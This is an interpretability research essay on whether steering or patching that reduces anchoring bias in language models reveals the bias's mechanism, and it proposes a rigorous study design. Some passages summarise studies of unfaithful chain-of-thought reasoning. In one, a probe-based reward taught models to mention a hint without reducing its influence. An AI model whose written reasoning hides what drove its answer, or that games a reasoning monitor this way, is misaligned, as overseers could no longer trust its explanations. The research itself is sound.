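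Both anchoring studies traced an answer that the model gave immediately. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, which gives the anchor a second way to affect the answer. The wheel's number may appear in the reasoning ("65% seems too high, so perhaps 55%"), and that text is then part of the model's input when it produces an estimate. Intervening on the activations at the end of the prompt can miss this effect, and deleting the number from the reasoning can leave the anchor's influence on the activations in place.

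The text is itself a mediator, so researchers can patch it. They would save the reasoning from the control prompt and from the triggered prompt, and then have the model answer each prompt with each text. These answers are invented:

| Prompt | Reasoning text from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Control run | 42 |
| Control | Triggered run | 57 |
| Triggered | Control run | 46 |
| Triggered | Triggered run | 60 |

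In this case most of the bias passes through the text, since replacing the text lowers the anchored answer by 14 of the 18 points. The other 4 points come from the prompt without passing through the text. A text that mentions the wheel makes no sense after a prompt without one, so the text in the second row may need a light edit.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma and Qwen models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots on questions the models had answered correctly, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning with a mistake in it, between 10% and 78% changed. On questions about anachronisms, where the models hardly needed the reasoning, more than half of the answers followed the faulty text. So a model's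 answer can be determined before it writes any reasoning, and faulty reasoning can still change it.

A probe at the last token before the reasoning could usually predict the final answer. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles, on which most of the models did better when they wrote out the steps. Steering along the probe's direction while the models wrote their reasoning and answers often reversed the answer, and more often than steering along perpendicular directions of equal length. In the smaller models, steering along the perpendicular directions also reversed many answers, up to about half, which is the rate random guessing would produce.

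The steered texts show how the two routes can interact. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When it was steered toward "plausible", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model reasoned correctly but gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. If an anchor acts like this steering vector, the written reasoning may look like an independent argument for a number that the anchor had already influenced.

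Cox and colleagues note that they steered every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so some of the reversals may come from steering the words "yes" and "no" directly. Testing this would require stopping the steering before the answer begins. Similarly, patching the anchor's activations only while the model reads the prompt, only while it reasons, or only while it answers would separate the anchor's effects at each stage.

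The internal route may also be weaker in models trained to reason. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the same probes were less accurate on most tasks, and steering hardly changed any answers. Steering failed even on anachronisms, where the probe had an AUROC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the text they generate. The test is only weak evidence because it covers one model and one steering method, but it is consistent with the observation that reasoning models still show anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, 25% of questions were anchored for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it showed little anchoring.

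A model may use some of the same internal processes whether it answers directly or reasons first. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active at the answer both with and without written reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the model's answer far more than removing random active features. The amount of overlap between the two cases poorly predicted the size of this effect, and the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts that mattered. The questions were ordinary tests of knowledge and logic, so whether an anchor acts on the shared features is still unknown.

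Changing only the text has had uneven results. The 2025 anchoring study told two models to set their own criteria for an answer, ignoring any reference value, and then to answer again. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of anchored questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% when the prompt asked for a comparison with the anchor, but rose from 29.0% to 33.3% with unrelated numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share fell from 43.3% to 34.5% in the comparison condition and rose from 35.0% to 50.0% with unrelated numbers.

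Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to check for a bias either. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints to exam questions and trained a probe to detect when a hint had shifted a model's answer. In the flagged cases, the written reasoning of three models acknowledged the hint only 23% to 29% of the time. The researchers also changed an intermediate result in the written steps of multiplication problems and checked whether the final sum changed accordingly. A probe trained on the outcomes estimated that the answer depended on the written steps in 38% of problems for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Qwen3 8B.

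Hong and colleagues then rewarded the models for reasoning that matched what the probe detected. On the exam questions, the models learned to mention the hint more often, but the hint influenced their answers as before.

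## When a successful intervention misidentifies the mechanism

When steering reduces a bias, it is tempting to conclude that the bias came from the steered direction. For anchoring, the argument would go like this:

1. The intervention changed the activations along a direction d.
2. The direction d stands for the anchor's influence.
3. The anchored answers improved.
4. Therefore, the bias arose from d.

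### Checking each step

The intervention certainly changed the activations along d, but it rarely changed only that. If d has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for some other property, subtracting 10 units of d also lowers the other property's reading by 3. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on the resulting side effects in a simplified linear model. The part of the limit that depends on the intervention is proportional to

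δ² · Σ (d_k · d_j)²

where δ is the size of the change to feature j, and the sum covers every other feature k. Side effects are therefore small if the feature directions are almost perpendicular.

Miller and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with such directions and adapted Gemma 2 2B to work with it. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still solved the maths problem. Their method makes interventions cleaner, but because it modifies the model, it cannot show where a bias came from in the original.

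The steering vector d may capture more than the anchor's influence, because the prompts used to produce it may also differ in length, wording or expected answer. The anchored answers may have improved because adding d disturbed the model in general, which random vectors can also do.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. For example, aspirin can relieve a headache even though a lack of aspirin did not cause it.

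### A second route to the right answer

Suppose a model's answer to the African question is

answer = q + a − c

where q is the answer it would give without an anchor, a is what the anchor adds, and c is what an unrelated "caution" route subtracts. Let q be 42, and let a be +18 when the wheel lands on 65 and −16 when it lands on 10. The caution route is inactive until steering sets c to 18. The anchored answer then falls from 60 to 42, although the anchor still adds 18.

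The table compares this with an intervention that blocks the anchor's route, and with two other ways of offsetting the anchor. In one, caution acts only when the prompt contains a number. In the other, steering moves every percentage estimate three quarters of the way toward 40.

| Prompt | No steering | Anchor's route blocked | Caution on every prompt | Caution if there is a number | Pull toward 40 |
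|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel | 42 | 42 | 24 | 42 | 40.5 |
| Wheel on 65 | 60 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Wheel on 10 | 26 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 36.5 |
| Another question without a wheel (true answer 90%) | 90 | 90 | 72 | 90 | 52.5 |

If a study tested only the high anchor, all four interventions would appear successful. Adding a control prompt without the wheel reveals the intervention that makes the model cautious on every prompt, because the control answer falls to 24, but it misses the one that makes the model cautious only when the prompt contains a number, since the control prompt has none.

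Testing a low anchor shows that steering has not reduced the anchoring effect. With the wheel on 10, steering lowers the answer from 26 to 8, further from the 42 the model gives without the wheel. The gap between the answers for high and low anchors is still 34 points, so the anchoring index is 0.62 both before and after steering.

Pulling answers toward 40% reduces the effect of both anchors and hardly changes the control answer. Researchers would have to test another question to discover that the model now gives moderate percentages whatever the facts. A debiasing study therefore needs questions with a wide range of correct answers.

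If researchers know the anchor's route, they can also patch it with its control value while the steering stays on. Under either form of caution, the patch would lower the anchored answer from 42 to 24, because the anchor was still adding 18. If steering had blocked the route, the patch would change nothing.

A fixed offset of 18 is right for only one size of anchor effect, and testing the same anchor repeatedly would not reveal this. Users can reasonably care only about the model's answers, and not how the model reaches them, as long as the offset works on the prompts they actually use.

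Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiments show that misleading evidence can look convincing. Before they optimised the edits, the attention heads chosen by probes outperformed random heads with p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Yet none of the five heads that later proved sufficient by themselves had high probe accuracy.

### Activations outside the normal range

Steering and patching can push activations to values that no prompt would produce, even if every number comes from a real run. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

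Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough patches of this kind will push activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also tested average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and learned directions in real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

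They use a small network to show how this can mislead. It receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if its units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. Subtracting B's average activation from A's gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

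| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B's into A's, but the first changes class only because of u₃. This unit is zero for every natural activation, so it doesn't help the network recognise A, even though steering the first B depends on it.

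As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A's. The network then no longer chooses A, and they conclude that the effect came from leaving the natural range. The check is less conclusive than it seems, because it also cancels the second B's change of class, which involved only a normally active unit. Both steered activations end up at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A's, which the network classifies as B.

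Pushing activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless. A change has no effect if it affects no later layer's output, and making a number too large does no harm if later layers use only its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. An unnatural activation may be acceptable in a study of whether steering improves answers, but it is a serious weakness in a study of how the model normally produces them.

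Even the practical claim can fail in a new context. In an extended version of the network, the extra activity in u₃ has no effect until a context variable exceeds 0.75. Above that value, the network switches to a third class. With natural activations, it cannot switch to that class at any value below 1.

One remedy is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations that have the intended properties. In an artificial task, this lowered the distance between intervened and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked over 99% of the time. Interventions that stayed closer also transferred better to classes left out of training, and distance explained 73% of the variance in success. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, similar training reduced the distance without making the interventions less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller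 distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

To test anchoring, researchers can copy activations between a prompt where a wheel lands on 65 and one where it lands on 10. This is likely to keep activations closer to their natural range than adding a fixed vector many times as long as the natural change in activation.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can be misleading even if it is small and changes the answer exactly as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

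h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The input affects the output through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would affect it, but h₂ is always zero.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces h with h + [(h′ − h)·v]v, where h′ comes from another run. Let x be 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ alone gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃ at all, gives

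h = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

This direction combines h₁, which differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which never differs between them. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, and h₂ changes the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction carries x, but h₃ carries it, and the patch leaves h₃ at its old value of 1.

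Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere, John hands something over, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The model normally prefers "Mary". They trained two directions, one in a feed-forward layer and one in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the score advantage of the right name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

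| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's advantage | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the correct name's advantage, but patching one direction in the layer reduced it by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output eliminated most of this effect, as one would expect if that part were activating another, dormant part. Such directions should be easy to find, because at least three quarters of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no influence on its output.

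Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation can include such directions too. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part of h₃, the direction everyone accepts as correct. Patching along the remainder gives only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also count as an illusion by that test.

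This calculation uses a shortened vector, though. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe patches along the whole line through the remainder, which requires rescaling the remainder to length 1. The output is then 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes after the same rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. The GPT-2 result is better evidence for the problem than the test's behaviour in the toy example.

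Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a finding, because the patch changed only 4.2% of answers. They note that lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve its score advantage without changing the answer. That is true, but GPT-2 favored the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so halving that name's advantage was a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that a few components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

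Despite the dispute, Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that a direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for one in the feed-forward layer. Requiring a high share of changed answers would have ruled out the suspicious feed-forward direction, but it would not have helped in the copying network, where the misleading patch always produces the intended output.

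Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a direction can help predict and control a model even if it misrepresents the model's normal mechanism. But the claim that a bias arose from a direction is about the normal mechanism, so the concern raised by Makelov and colleagues still applies.

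Dormant pathways may also explain why an edit can install a fact in a layer that never stored it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, so an edit could work by activating such a pathway. This would fit the weak link between patching results and editing success that Hase and colleagues found across several editing methods.

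### Several explanations that fit the same results

Even if an intervention keeps activations in their normal range and activates nothing dormant, its success may fit more than one account of the mechanism. To test how many accounts can fit, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks whose possible explanations they could list. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

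The researchers found 85 parts of this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also looked for units that could represent the intermediate steps of two different XOR algorithms. In 159 cases, swapping the values of those units between runs always had the effect expected under that algorithm. These cases included several places in the network for each algorithm.

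The count of 85 is less surprising than it sounds, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a part passed if it handled noisy versions of them. The 159 matches are more relevant to steering and patching, because a match counted only if it predicted the results of interventions.

Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that a language model's many tasks might also limit the number. But increasing the size of the networks' hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700.

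Studies of language models disagree about whether circuits with different components can replace one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other prompts led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A causal claim can therefore depend on how researchers remove a component.

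Steering vectors have a similar problem, and for a small push it is easy to see why. The change in an estimate is approximately

α · (g · v)

where g lists how quickly the estimate changes with each activation. Any part of v perpendicular to g makes no difference. If g = (1, 0), then v = (1, 5) and v = (1, −5) change the estimate equally, although their cosine similarity is −0.92. In a model with 4,096 activations per position, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to g.

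Venkatesh and Kurapath apply this argument to a model's full output, which requires that some directions affect none of the next-word scores. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. Their proof covers only small pushes. Varied tests also reduce the problem, because g differs between prompts, so two vectors with the same effect on one question may have different effects on another.

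Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their networks, and they question whether researchers should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than a completely different one. Researchers could instead accept several explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that they should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches a single true structure.

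That works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, which can all be true. It does not reconcile "steering blocked the anchor" with "steering added an offset", because these predict different answers when the wheel lands on 10, so researchers can test them against each other. If two accounts agree on everything anyone could measure, the choice between them hardly matters for reducing a bias.

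### How refusal steering acts inside a model

Few studies trace what a steering vector does after researchers add it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for vectors that make a model refuse requests when added and comply when subtracted. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In the first two, they compared an average-difference vector with two trained vectors, one trained on example responses and the other on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

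They patched activations between steered and unsteered runs of the same text to find the pathways that carry the steering effect. Circuits containing 8% to 11% of the pathways recovered 85% of the effect. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more when a smaller circuit was compared with a larger one. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size carried less than 10%.

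Vectors that look different can work in much the same way, which partly answers the worry about different vectors with the same effect. However, Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal. Steering toward another behaviour at the same layer might use many of the same pathways, in which case the overlap would reflect how steering spreads in general.

Cheng and colleagues then examined an attention head's *attention scores*, which determine which positions it reads from, and its *value vectors*, which determine what it copies from them. They kept each at its unsteered value while steering the rest of the model. Separately, they removed the steering vector's direct effect on value vectors and on feed-forward blocks. The table shows how much of the steering effect was lost, averaged over three models and two sets of prompts.

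| What they shielded from steering | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.8% | 3–15% |
| Value vectors | 64.0% | 47–96% |
| Direct effect on value vectors only | 47.0% | 17–86% |
| Direct effect on feed-forward blocks only | 45.2% | 23–76% |

Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what attention heads write, not where they attend. This is partly because the same vector is added at every position, so a head picks up about the same contribution from it wherever it attends. Steering only selected positions might depend more on the attention scores.

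Some of the heads' output is interpretable. In Gemma, one head turned all three steering vectors into a signal for words similar to "forbidden". The vectors also shared some of their most important dimensions. In Llama, keeping 9 of the 3,072 numbers in the average-difference vector lowered its success on a separate set of harmful requests by only about 5%.

These circuits show how an added vector produces or prevents refusal, but not what normally causes a model to refuse, because they come from comparing steered runs with unsteered ones rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. Agreement between steering methods is therefore weak evidence about the normal cause, since the methods could all act through the same pathway even if the model doesn't normally use it to refuse.

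In an anchoring task, the number on the wheel can influence the final answer only if attention heads copy it, or something computed from it, to later positions. If debiasing vectors work like refusal vectors, they could lower the estimate by changing what the heads write, while the heads still read the anchor as before. To find out, researchers would have to compare the pathways that carry the steering effect with those that carry the anchor's effect in the unsteered model.

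## A study design that would support the causal claim

No experiment so far has tested every step in the inference from the finding that steering lowered the anchored answers to the conclusion that the anchor acted through the steered direction. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose standards for such claims, and researchers could combine these standards to design a study of anchoring that tests every step.

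### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Applied to anchoring, the ladder looks like this:

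| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts how far the anchor will move an answer | The anchor's influence is decodable at this layer | The model uses what the probe reads |
| Steering along a direction changes anchored answers on average | Steering here changes answers under the tested conditions | This direction is the mechanism of anchoring |
| In one run, changing the direction would have moved the answer from 60 to 42 | The change would have removed the bias in this run | It would do the same for other prompts |

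Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt again with one activation changed. This makes counterfactual claims easier to test than in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a claim about one direction in one run, since everything before the change stays the same and the model recomputes everything after it. A claim about "the anchor's influence" as a whole is harder to verify, because nobody has yet defined that influence in terms of activations.

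Joshi and colleagues also had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 papers. By its grading, the wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest more than the method supported. This figure depends heavily on the grader, since seven models with identical instructions gave results from 34% to 66%. The paper also ranks the key word "encodes" inconsistently, on the top rung in its grading guide but on the lowest in its checklist for authors.

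Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. For activation patching, they name three assumptions: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant ones, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 papers in a second audit, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not tell what sections the papers contained.

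The most recent framework, from November 2026, concerns a different question: whether a model represents the path it did not choose in a small puzzle. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, lists four kinds of evidence and the strongest conclusion each allows:

| Evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The signal changes when only the unchosen path changes | The signal tracks that path in this comparison |
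| Simpler predictors, such as one using only the prompt, do worse | Those particular shortcuts do not explain the signal |
| Internal activity changes as the task demands more search | The result is compatible with a particular kind of computation |
| Changing the representation has the predicted effect | The representation contributes causally, if the change was selective |

Sion fixed a probe and its layer in advance and opened the test data once. The probe was right about both puzzles in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple predictor based on the text and the model's choice. In later checks, the probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so Sion does not conclude that the information was absent. Sion ran no interventions, so the causal part of the framework remains untried.

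The closest published precedent for an anchoring study is *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). Three small models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models still used the expert's choice when they explained their answers.

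In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction decoded the named option almost perfectly, and removing it changed the explanation more than removing a random direction did. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A study with only random directions as controls would have missed this. Removing the original direction had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a larger effect exists elsewhere in the model.

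### A proposed study of anchoring

The design proposed here applies these standards to test whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates partly through a direction d, at one layer and the last token of the prompt. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B would be a good subject because its estimates moved further toward the anchors than those of the other three models Owusu and colleagues tested.

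| Step | What researchers do | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the bias effect | Ask every question with a high anchor, a low anchor and no number | The anchors do not pull the answers toward themselves |
| 2. Find the direction | Fit d on some trigger wordings and test it on others | d works only with the wordings used to fit it |
| 3. Intervene in both signs | Weaken and strengthen the anchor's effect along d | Both changes shrink the anchoring index, or neither affects it |
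| 4. Compare directions | Repeat with random, label-swapped and unrelated-bias directions | These shrink the index as much as d does |
| 5. Measure mediation | Exchange only the activation along d between runs | The exchange moves a negligible share of the bias effect |
| 6. Restore the component | Block the anchor early on, then put back only its effect along d | The bias does not return |
| 7. Check side effects | Measure accuracy, control answers and general ability at the same strength | The index shrinks only because the answers have become worse or more uniform |

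**Step 1** requires questions whose correct answers span a wide range and on which the model's control answers vary. The control prompt can replace the anchor number with a string of X's, as in Owusu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers should not select questions for their large anchoring effects, because some of those effects will be large by chance and will shrink in a second test even without an intervention.

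**Step 2** computes d, the average difference between activations with a high anchor and those with a low one. The two prompts differ only in the number, so d cannot capture the mention of a wheel or the length of the prompt. It may still capture the size of any number, relevant or not, so step 7 includes questions where the number matters. Noël's estimate of nine wordings for a different property is a reasonable starting point. Researchers could fit d on six wordings, including roulette wheels, dice and page numbers, and keep the other three for the test.

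**Step 3** should not subtract a fixed vector, because that would leave the difference between the runs unchanged at the steered layer. Researchers can instead change the anchored activation h_T relative to the control activation h_C:

h′ = h_T − k · [(h_T − h_C) · d] d

where d has length 1. At k = 1, the activation along d has its control value, and at k = −1 the anchor's effect along d is twice as large. If d carried the entire effect and the model responded linearly, the African question would give these answers:

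| k | Wheel on 65 | Wheel on 10 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 78 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 60 | 26 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 34 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

General disruption would probably shrink the index at both k = 1 and k = −1, whereas a general push toward caution would leave it unchanged.

Luo and colleagues used a similar pair of tests on their vector against sycophancy. Reversing the vector's sign reversed the effect, from 4.23 to −3.90, as would be expected if it acts on sycophancy. But the second test suggests that it made models oppose the user whether the user was right or wrong. The researchers steered two models on facts about which the user was either wrong or right, and scored the answers in two ways. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right.

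**Step 4** requires the change along each comparison direction in the anchoring study to be as large as the change along d. In a model with 3,584 activations per position, two runs typically differ along a random direction by only about a sixtieth of their total distance. Exchanging activations along such a direction changes almost nothing, so d would easily show the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh found this problem in the one comparison that met all the preset criteria, where the change along the tested direction was about three times as large as the change along one control and twelve times as large as the change along the other.

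Even if d had a larger effect than random directions, that would not show that d is exactly the right direction. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the learned vector had 73% of its effect on average. Comparing d with directions for unrelated biases, such as a preference for the first option, would also test whether any vector learned from biased prompts would work.

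**Step 5** should begin by replacing the whole activation vector at the chosen place in the anchored run with the one from the control run, which shows how much of the bias passes through that place. If this lowers the anchored answer from 60 to 45, and replacing only the part along d lowers it to 50, then d accounts for 10 of the 15 points. If replacing the part along d had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, it might have activated a dormant pathway. Researchers should decide in advance how large a share is enough, perhaps a quarter. They should also test the reverse replacement, from the anchored run into the control run.

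If much of the bias remains after the exchange, the anchor may be acting through other directions. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Researchers can then fit new probes repeatedly to find and remove further directions, using random removals as controls, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.

In **step 6**, researchers should stop all later positions from attending to the number, which should bring the anchored answer close to 42, and then restore only the anchor's effect along d. If d carries the bias, the answer should rise again, and inserting the value from the low-anchor run should lower it. Removing the activation along d and putting the same value back in the same place would be a mistake, because it would just recreate the original run.

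**Step 7** needs a version of the intervention that works without the control run, because the formula in step 3 cannot change control answers. This version could, for example, replace the control value with an average or a prediction. Researchers should test it on ordinary questions, standard benchmarks, and questions where the number is relevant.

The study's positive controls determine how to interpret a null result. Exchanging the whole vector tests whether the anchor's influence passes through the chosen place at all. Luo and colleagues also used, as a control, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed all their tests in two model families, which shows that their criteria could be met.

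### How many questions

Suppose researchers count biased answers with and without steering, using separate questions for each condition. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of biased answers. The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which means that the test detects a real effect of this size four times in five.

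Using the same questions in both conditions is more efficient, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The required number then depends on how many answers steering changes in either direction. The last column assumes one in five:

| Fall in biased answers | Questions per group, separate groups | Questions, same ones in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 155 |
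| 50% to 47% | 4,353 | 1,742 |

With 50 questions per group, a study could reliably detect only a fall from 50% to about 24%.

Anchoring varies in degree, so the study would do better to compare each question's anchoring index before and after the intervention. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting an average fall of 0.1 requires about 197 questions, and 400 questions are enough to detect a fall of 0.07. Sampling ten answers per prompt makes each measurement more precise, but ten answers to each of 40 questions are no substitute for 400 different questions.

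Showing that an intervention does little harm can take more data than showing that it works. If steering changes 3% of benchmark answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, it takes about 2,355 questions to rule out a drop in accuracy of more than one percentage point.

Researchers should also run the planned analysis on simulated data that contain no effect. Simulations showed that a predictor without information could be right about both members of a pair up to 50% of the time, rather than the 25% Sion had assumed. The correct answers always differed within a pair, so a predictor that always gives two different guesses gets either both right or both wrong.

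### How many random directions

The usual p-value for comparing d with B random directions is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where b is the number of random directions that do at least as well as d. With 20 directions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. The learned direction then has to beat all of them, since a single random direction that does as well raises p to 0.095.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more directions. Luo and colleagues first used 100 from each of three sources, with a threshold of 0.01. Even if the learned vector had beaten them all, its corrected p-value would have been 3/101, or 0.030, so they increased the number to 320. In the anchoring study, 199 directions from each of three sources would allow a corrected p-value as low as 0.015. Researchers should also report the size of the difference, because a small p-value does not mean a large effect.

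A poor comparison can also make a result look better than it is. In one test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

### Fixing the layer and strength in advance

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. Testing an ineffective direction at each layer with a 5% false-positive rate would give a 76% chance of at least one false success if the tests were independent. Neighbouring layers behave similarly, so the real chance is lower, but trying many steering strengths raises it.

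An effect in Eftekharizadeh's results disappeared on new data. On the data used to choose settings, removing the tested direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018, and the interval excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

The anchoring study therefore needs three separate sets of questions for fitting d, choosing the layer and strength, and running the final test. Researchers should publish the chosen settings, the measures and the criteria for success before they open the final test set. If the test fails, they can try a new idea, but only with new test questions.

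Eftekharizadeh goes further and forbids choosing the layer by the effect of intervening there, even on separate data. This rule is unnecessary if the final test uses new questions. The study instead used the layer where the expert's choice was most decodable, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models for which the paper names it. Such layers are often poor for steering, which may explain why the effects were so small.

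Each label-swapped control direction should get its own best layer and strength, chosen by the same search used for the real direction. Otherwise, researchers would be comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the full selection procedure of the real run in every comparison run with shuffled labels. It adds that even clearly outperforming such controls does not prove that the mechanism is unique.

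### Whether a useful fix needs a known mechanism

Many users would be satisfied with a model that stops following irrelevant numbers, whatever the reason, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. In 2025, the researcher Neel Nanda and others proposed judging work on models' internals by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere.

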